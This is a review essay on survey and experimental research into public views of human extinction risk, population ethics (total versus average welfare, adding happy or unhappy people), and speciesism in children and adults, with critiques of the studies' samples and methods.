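All the American samples in the 2026 paper and the British sample in the 2019 paper came from Prolific. People who sign up for paid online surveys aren't representative of the public, and only 35% of the British participants were women. This matters less for the experiments, which compare randomly assigned groups, than for percentages meant to describe a country. The Chinese sample is weaker still, with 143 people left after the researchers excluded 59 for failing an attention check. Its median of 15% was not significantly different from the American median of 5%.

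*Public Opinion about Existential Risk* reports a July 2018 survey of 395 Americans, in which the median estimate of the chance of human extinction was 1% within 50 years, 5% within 100 and 20% within 500. The 100-year figure matches the one Coleman and colleagues found. But the same post describes earlier surveys by Spencer Greenberg in which two groups of more than 200 people answered an identically worded question, with median answers of 1% and 0.00001%. A commenter suggested that people often write "1%" to mean "very unlikely". If so, the 5% figure is better evidence that people take extinction seriously than of how likely they think it is.

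The 2018 survey supports one of the later findings, since people who thought extinction was more likely wanted the government to give it only slightly more priority (correlations of 0.18 to 0.19). About 49 participants also said, without being asked, that they rarely or never think about the subject.

Questions about extinction from artificial intelligence (AI) show the same problem. Elsey and Moss (2024), in *British public perception of existential risks*, mention an earlier American survey with a median estimate of 15% for extinction caused by AI before 2100. That is three times the 5% that Coleman and colleagues' American participants gave for all causes together. In a 2023 survey reported in *Perceptions of Sentient AI and Other Digital Minds* (2024), 48% of participants agreed that AI is likely to cause human extinction, but agreeing with a statement is a different task from estimating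 a percentage.

Elsey and Moss asked 1,452 British adults to name the three most likely causes of human extinction in the next century, rather than to estimate probabilities, and weighted the answers to represent the population. Climate change came first at 58%, followed by nuclear weapons and other weapons of mass destruction at 42% and pandemics at 37%. Only 9% mentioned AI, though about 17% had chosen it when the pollster YouGov offered a list. Coleman and colleagues chose to ask about extinction in general, and named examples such as nuclear war and AI in some studies. They say future work should test whether asking about a single cause changes the answers.

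Estimates can depend just as much on who is asked. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports that, before the event, the Harvard audience's median estimate of the chance of extinction or permanent disempowerment by AI was between 40% and 60%. AI researchers who answered a similar question in 2023 gave a median of 5%. The people at Harvard had chosen to attend an event on the subject, and AI had advanced considerably between the two surveys.

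No independent team seems to have repeated the 2019 experiments or the two attempts to change priorities. Schubert and colleagues replicated their own main results in a second country, and Coleman and colleagues confirmed that most people think extinction would be bad, but Caviola is an author of both papers. The American figures may also be out of date, since the researchers collected the last of them in March 2024. In September 2026, a post by a researcher resigning from the AI company Anthropic drew more than 110 million views and made the chance of extinction a subject of wide public argument, according to Axios' *AI's extinction debate breaks containment* (2026). People who had never considered the question when surveyed may well have an opinion now.

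## What the studies found about future people and the moral circle

Whether extinction is far worse than a disaster that humanity survives depends largely on whether it is good for more people to exist. This is a question in population ethics, the study of how to compare outcomes that differ in how many people exist and how well off they are. In *Population ethical intuitions*, the one paper on longtermism that credits EA Funds, Caviola and colleagues ran nine experiments to find out how much happiness ordinary people think it takes to outweigh suffering, whether they think it good to add happy people to the world, and whether they judge a population by its total or its average welfare.

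All the participants were Americans who took the surveys online. The abstract reports 5,776 participants, but the samples add up to 4,776, or 4,191 after exclusions, so the published total is probably a mistake.

### Happiness against suffering

In the first experiment, 474 participants imagined a world where everyone is either extremely happy, as if falling in love, or extremely unhappy, as if under torture. They said what percentage of people would have to be happy for it to be better that the world exists than not. The average answer was 76%, or about three happy people for each unhappy one. Participants who considered the share of happy time in a single life gave almost the same answer, 75%.

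Torture may be more intense than falling in love. In a later experiment with 278 participants, the researchers therefore described mild happiness and mild suffering as equally intense, and added that anyone who had an hour of each would call the two hours neutral overall. The average answer fell to 62%, which still gave suffering more weight than happiness. But the most common answer was 51%, and 37% of participants gave either 50% or 51%, weighing the two about equally.

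The question's wording may explain part of the average result. Stijn Bruers, one of two experts who assessed the paper for The Unjournal, which commissions evaluations of published research, pointed out that the researchers asked when a world would be positive overall but not when it would be negative. People might want a clear majority of happy people before calling a world positive and also a clear majority of unhappy people before calling it negative, in which case they would be weighing happiness and unhappiness equally.

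Another result in the paper fits his suggestion. The researchers gave some participants a scale from −100 (the worst suffering imaginable) to +100 (the greatest bliss), and asked what percentage of a population would have to be extremely happy to outweigh the rest, who were mildly unhappy. Even if "mildly unhappy" meant −20, 17% would be enough by simple arithmetic. The average answer was 62%, as if participants wanted a happy majority regardless of how happy or unhappy people were.

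### Adding a new person

Many philosophers think that creating a happy person is neither good nor bad. Jan Narveson wrote in 1973 that we favour making people happy but are "neutral about making happy people". Most who agree still think it is bad to create someone whose life is full of suffering. Philosophers call this pair of views the asymmetry.

On average, Caviola and colleagues' participants judged that adding a happy person makes the world better and adding an unhappy person makes it worse. This conflicts with both neutrality, the view that adding a person makes the world neither better nor worse, and the asymmetry, the view that only adding an unhappy person matters. In one experiment, 157 people imagined a world of one million people with neutral lives, then rated how much better or worse it would be with one more person. On a scale where 4 meant no change and 7 meant much better,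 the average was 5.06 for a happy person (+100) and 3.08 for an unhappy person (−100), about equally far from 4.

The pattern was the same in a second experiment, with 369 people, both for a world of 10 billion and for an empty one. The ratings were stronger for the empty world, at 5.64 and 2.38. An empty world has nobody else for the newcomer to help or harm, so participants could not have been thinking about side effects.

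Earlier work by the economist Dean Spears supports the same conclusion. He asked people what should matter to a couple deciding whether to have another child. Nearly 75% said both a happy life and a life of suffering would be relevant, and only 15% said suffering alone would be. But Bruers had only "weak confidence" in the result, because he expected people's answers to depend on which other populations they could choose.

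People also seem to value adding one happy person more consistently than adding many. In another experiment, 789 participants chose between two civilisations that would last for millions of years, one ten times the size of the other. Half the participants were told that everyone in both was equally happy, and the other half that everyone was equally unhappy. The researchers ruled out overcrowding and shortages.

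| Average rating (1 = prefer smaller, 7 = prefer larger) | 1,000 or 10,000 people | 1 million or 10 million | 1 billion or 10 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| Happy people | 5.12 | 4.33 | 3.71 |
| Unhappy people | 3.04 | 2.56 | 2.32 |

Participants preferred 10,000 happy people to 1,000, but preferred one billion to 10 billion. Some wrote that they worried about crowding despite the instructions, which may partly explain the reversal. By contrast, participants' preference for fewer unhappy people grew stronger as the numbers increased.

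### Total or average welfare

Caviola and colleagues tested whether people judge a population by its total or its average welfare. They offered 825 participants a choice such as 4,000 people at a welfare level of +60 or 6,000 at +40. Both populations have a total welfare of 240,000, but participants clearly preferred the smaller, happier one (2.28 on a scale where 4 meant no preference).

The researchers then tested the two standards against each other by asking 461 people to compare 1,000 people at +100 with a larger, less happy population. Participants would give up some average welfare for a larger total, but only while the average stayed high. They preferred 100,000 people at +90 to the original 1,000, were roughly indifferent when the 100,000 were at +70, and preferred the 1,000 when the larger population was at +50, even if it numbered a billion.

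The strangest result concerned unhappy populations. Suppose 1,000 people live at −10, so their lives are worse than no life at all, and another 1,000 people are added at −5. The average rises to −7.5, so the world has improved by that measure. But the total falls from −10,000 to −15,000, nobody is better off, and there are 1,000 more people whose lives are not worth living.

Caviola and colleagues tested more extreme cases of this kind on 245 people. One civilisation had 1,000 people at a happiness level of −100. The other had the same 1,000 people plus 1,000 more who were either slightly or much less unhappy. The researchers told half the participants to follow their first gut reaction and the other half to think long and hard.

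| Extra 1,000 people | Average welfare | Total welfare | Rating, gut reaction | Rating, reflection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | −100 | −100,000 | – | – |
| At −90 | −95 | −190,000 | 3.30 | 3.65 |
| At −50 | −75 | −150,000 | 2.61 | 2.98 |
| At −10 | −55 | −110,000 | 2.27 | 2.46 |

Every rating is below 4, which means that participants tended to prefer the world with the extra suffering people, even when those people were at −90, close to the worst suffering imaginable.

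The abstract reports that reflection strengthened people's preference for the better total. That holds for the happy and unhappy versions combined, and for the happy version alone, where the average rating rose from 3.33 to 3.91. In the unhappy version, which produced the oddest preference in the paper, the average rose only from 2.73 to 3.03, and the increase was not statistically significant (p = 0.51).

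When the researchers asked directly whether it is good or bad for new unhappy people to exist if they are less unhappy than the current average, participants typically said it is bad. About 35% of participants in the unhappy version gave that answer after choosing the world with the additional unhappy people. Caviola and colleagues suggest that people who compare two populations judge each as a whole, and may not notice that the only difference is the additional people. People may also replace the hard question with an easier one, such as how good the same mixture of experiences would be within one life, where being terrible throughout does seem worse than being terrible half the time.

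### What the answers mean for longtermism

The argument for preventing extinction for the sake of future lives depends on the premise that adding happy people makes the world better. The experiments on adding one person suggest that most people accept this premise. But the argument also depends on the world continuing to get better as the number of happy people grows, and participants stopped preferring the larger happy population at about the size of humanity today.

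People who care mainly about the average could still be longtermists, since most people who ever live may live in the future. But they would try to make future lives better, and would have no reason to want more of them.

Caviola and colleagues conclude that many people, especially on reflection, "may be supportive of a broadly totalist position", meaning one that judges populations by their total happiness. They add that it is too early to draw practical conclusions. Even this tentative conclusion seems stronger than the results support, because reflection moved the average answers by less than one point on a seven-point scale, and people who reflected still leaned towards 1,000 people with happiness of +100 over a billion people at +50.

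The Center for Reducing Suffering's *Popular views of population ethics imply a priority on preventing worst-case outcomes* offers a different interpretation of the same data, stressing how strongly participants objected to large unhappy populations. If suffering counts for more than happiness, and increasingly so in larger populations, the first aim should be to avoid a future with a great deal of suffering. The experiments support this interpretation at least as much as they support the case for a very large future population.

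### Concern for people in the future

In the preprint "Temporal distance reduces ingroup favoritism" (2024), Schubert, Caviola, Julian Savulescu and Nadira Faber conclude, as the title states, that people favour their own group less when the people affected are further away in time. *Intertemporal empathy decline*, a paper on feelings for future people, cites the preprint for the related point that social and temporal distance do not necessarily compound, so a foreigner in the distant future need not seem doubly remote.

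Less favouritism does not always mean a wider moral circle. People could show less of it because they treat distant foreigners better, or because they treat their own distant descendants as badly as they treat strangers.

The working paper *Social discounting outpredicts temporal discounting in intergenerational judgment*, by Law, Amormino and colleagues, compared two habits in 5,801 participants: valuing a benefit less when it goes to a more socially distant person, and valuing it less when it comes later. The first better predicted how people judge the interests of future generations. This gives some reason to suspect that people neglect those generations more because they are strangers than because they will live later.

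In *Caring for present and future generations alike*, Syropoulos, Law and Young (2024) studied people who already hold longtermist beliefs and found that those with stronger beliefs expressed more moral concern for others across both time and social distance, even after the researchers controlled for other future-oriented attitudes. This counts against the worry that longtermists care about future people at the expense of those alive now. But the finding is a correlation between survey answers, so it does not show that persuading someone of longtermism would make them care more about anybody.

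### Children, adults and animals

Wilks and Caviola (2021), in *Children Prioritize Humans Over Animals Less Than Adults Do*, asked 207 American children aged five to nine and 222 adults to imagine two sinking boats, each carrying between one and 100 humans, dogs or pigs. Participants could save the passengers of only one boat, or say that they could not decide.

When one boat held a human and the other a dog, 35% of the children saved the human, 28% saved the dog and the rest could not decide. Among adults, 85% saved the human and 8% the dog. With 100 dogs in the other boat, 71% of children saved the dogs, while 61% of adults still saved the one human. The abstract describes this as "almost all" adults, which overstates the result for dogs. Children favoured humans more clearly over pigs, by 57% to 18% with one of each, but still less than adults did.

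The obvious explanations do not account well for this result. Children did not rate dogs and pigs as more intelligent or more able to suffer than adults did. The result also held after excluding children who seemed to pick whichever boat had more in it. When the researchers asked another 61 children and 64 adults what a man who always does the right thing would do, the results were similar, so the children were not just saying which animals they liked.

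Wilks and Caviola suggest that people learn from society to see humans as special. They think this probably happens in adolescence, because the children's answers did not change significantly between the ages of five and nine. That is plausible, but the study included no teenagers, and most of the children were white and came from cities. Children who regularly spent time with dogs favoured them more, so familiarity matters too.

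Later studies support the basic difference. "Children value animals more than adults do" (Paruzel-Czachura and colleagues, including Wilks and Caviola, 2024) is a conceptual replication, which tests the same idea with a different method. A separate team, McGuire, Palmer and Faber, found in 2022 that, compared with adults, children thought farm animals deserved better treatment and eating meat was less acceptable, according to a summary by the food-research group TABLE. In *Becoming Speciesist* (2025), Caviola, Wilks and colleagues varied the mental abilities of humans and monkeys in experiments in the United States and Spain. They concluded that children were less speciesist than adults, meaning they gave less weight to species as such.

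*Humans first* examines the adult view more closely, in six studies with 2,217 participants. In the first, Caviola and colleagues asked 250 Americans whether a human or a chimpanzee should get the only dose of a life-saving medicine. The researchers described some of the humans as severely impaired and some of the chimpanzees as having language, self-awareness and a basic sense of right and wrong. When the chimpanzee was more able than the human, 66% chose the human, 14% chose the chimpanzee, and 20% said both choices were equally right. In a second study, which included chimpanzees with human or superhuman abilities, 53% still chose the human when the chimpanzee was more able.

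Some philosophers argue that an impaired human has full moral status because humans typically have advanced minds. Caviola and colleagues tested whether people reason this way by inventing an alien species. They told some participants that its typical members were as intelligent as humans, and others that its typical members were about as intelligent as monkeys. The share of people who put humans first did not differ significantly between the two groups (55% and 60%).

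People favoured humans less strongly when the animal had greater mental ability, but species mattered more than ability. Many participants also thought that a chimpanzee should put chimpanzees first, so part of the preference for humans looks like loyalty to one's own kind rather than a belief that humans are worth more from every point of view.

### What survey answers can show

The population experiments only work if participants accept the welfare numbers, and many struggled with them. In one experiment, 159 of 622 people misunderstood the zero point, and 96 of them thought it meant extreme unhappiness. In the comparison of 4,000 people at +60 with 6,000 at +40, only 47% recognised that the totals were equal. The Unjournal's second evaluator, an anonymous economist, suspected that some answers were close to random because the questions forced people to think in utilitarian terms. The evaluator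 also noted that people excluded for rejecting the scale may have good reasons to reject it.

The paper contains partial replies. The results were much the same when the researchers put the excluded participants back in, and when they kept only those who had done the sums correctly. When participants could answer that they did not know or that the question made no sense, fewer than 2% did. However, the researchers offered those answers only for the simple question about adding one person, so the result is little evidence about the harder comparisons. Reinstein called the paper a strong start and wanted replications in other countries with different wording. He searched for follow-up studies and found none.

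Such answers also may not predict what people would do very well. Caviola (2019) and his co-authors found that people's scores on a speciesism questionnaire predicted fairly well their donations to animals, the time they gave and the food they chose. But the sinking boats were hypothetical, and few people will ever choose between populations. Answers also change when people imagine acting instead of only judging. In preliminary studies, Caviola and colleagues asked what share of happy people would make participants willing to press a button that creates a world. According to the Center for Reducing Suffering, the required ratio of happy to unhappy people was roughly 100 to one, compared with about three to one or less when people only judged the world's value.

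The economist objected that no survey of what people think can show what they ought to think. Caviola and colleagues largely agree. They call their work purely descriptive and warn against drawing moral conclusions directly from the answers. But they argue that philosophers already rely on their own intuitions, so it helps to know where intuitions come from. If an intuition arises from an unreliable process, we have a reason to discount it, which philosophers call debunking. Kahane and Caviola consider whether this applies to common views about animals.

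Debunking works best for the preference for adding people who suffer. Participants rejected the idea when the researchers stated it plainly, so many had probably made a mistake by their own standards. Debunking works less well for the preference for humans. Adults learned this preference from society, but that does not make it wrong, since people also learn to oppose slavery from society.

People's views after reflection can't simply be trusted either. In the population studies, reflection moved people towards the total view, which many longtermists would welcome. But in a 2020 study, Caviola and Valerio Capraro found that people prioritised humans over animals more when they thought deliberatively than when they thought emotionally. Anyone who cites reflection as support for a larger future population has to explain why it should not also support a narrower moral circle.
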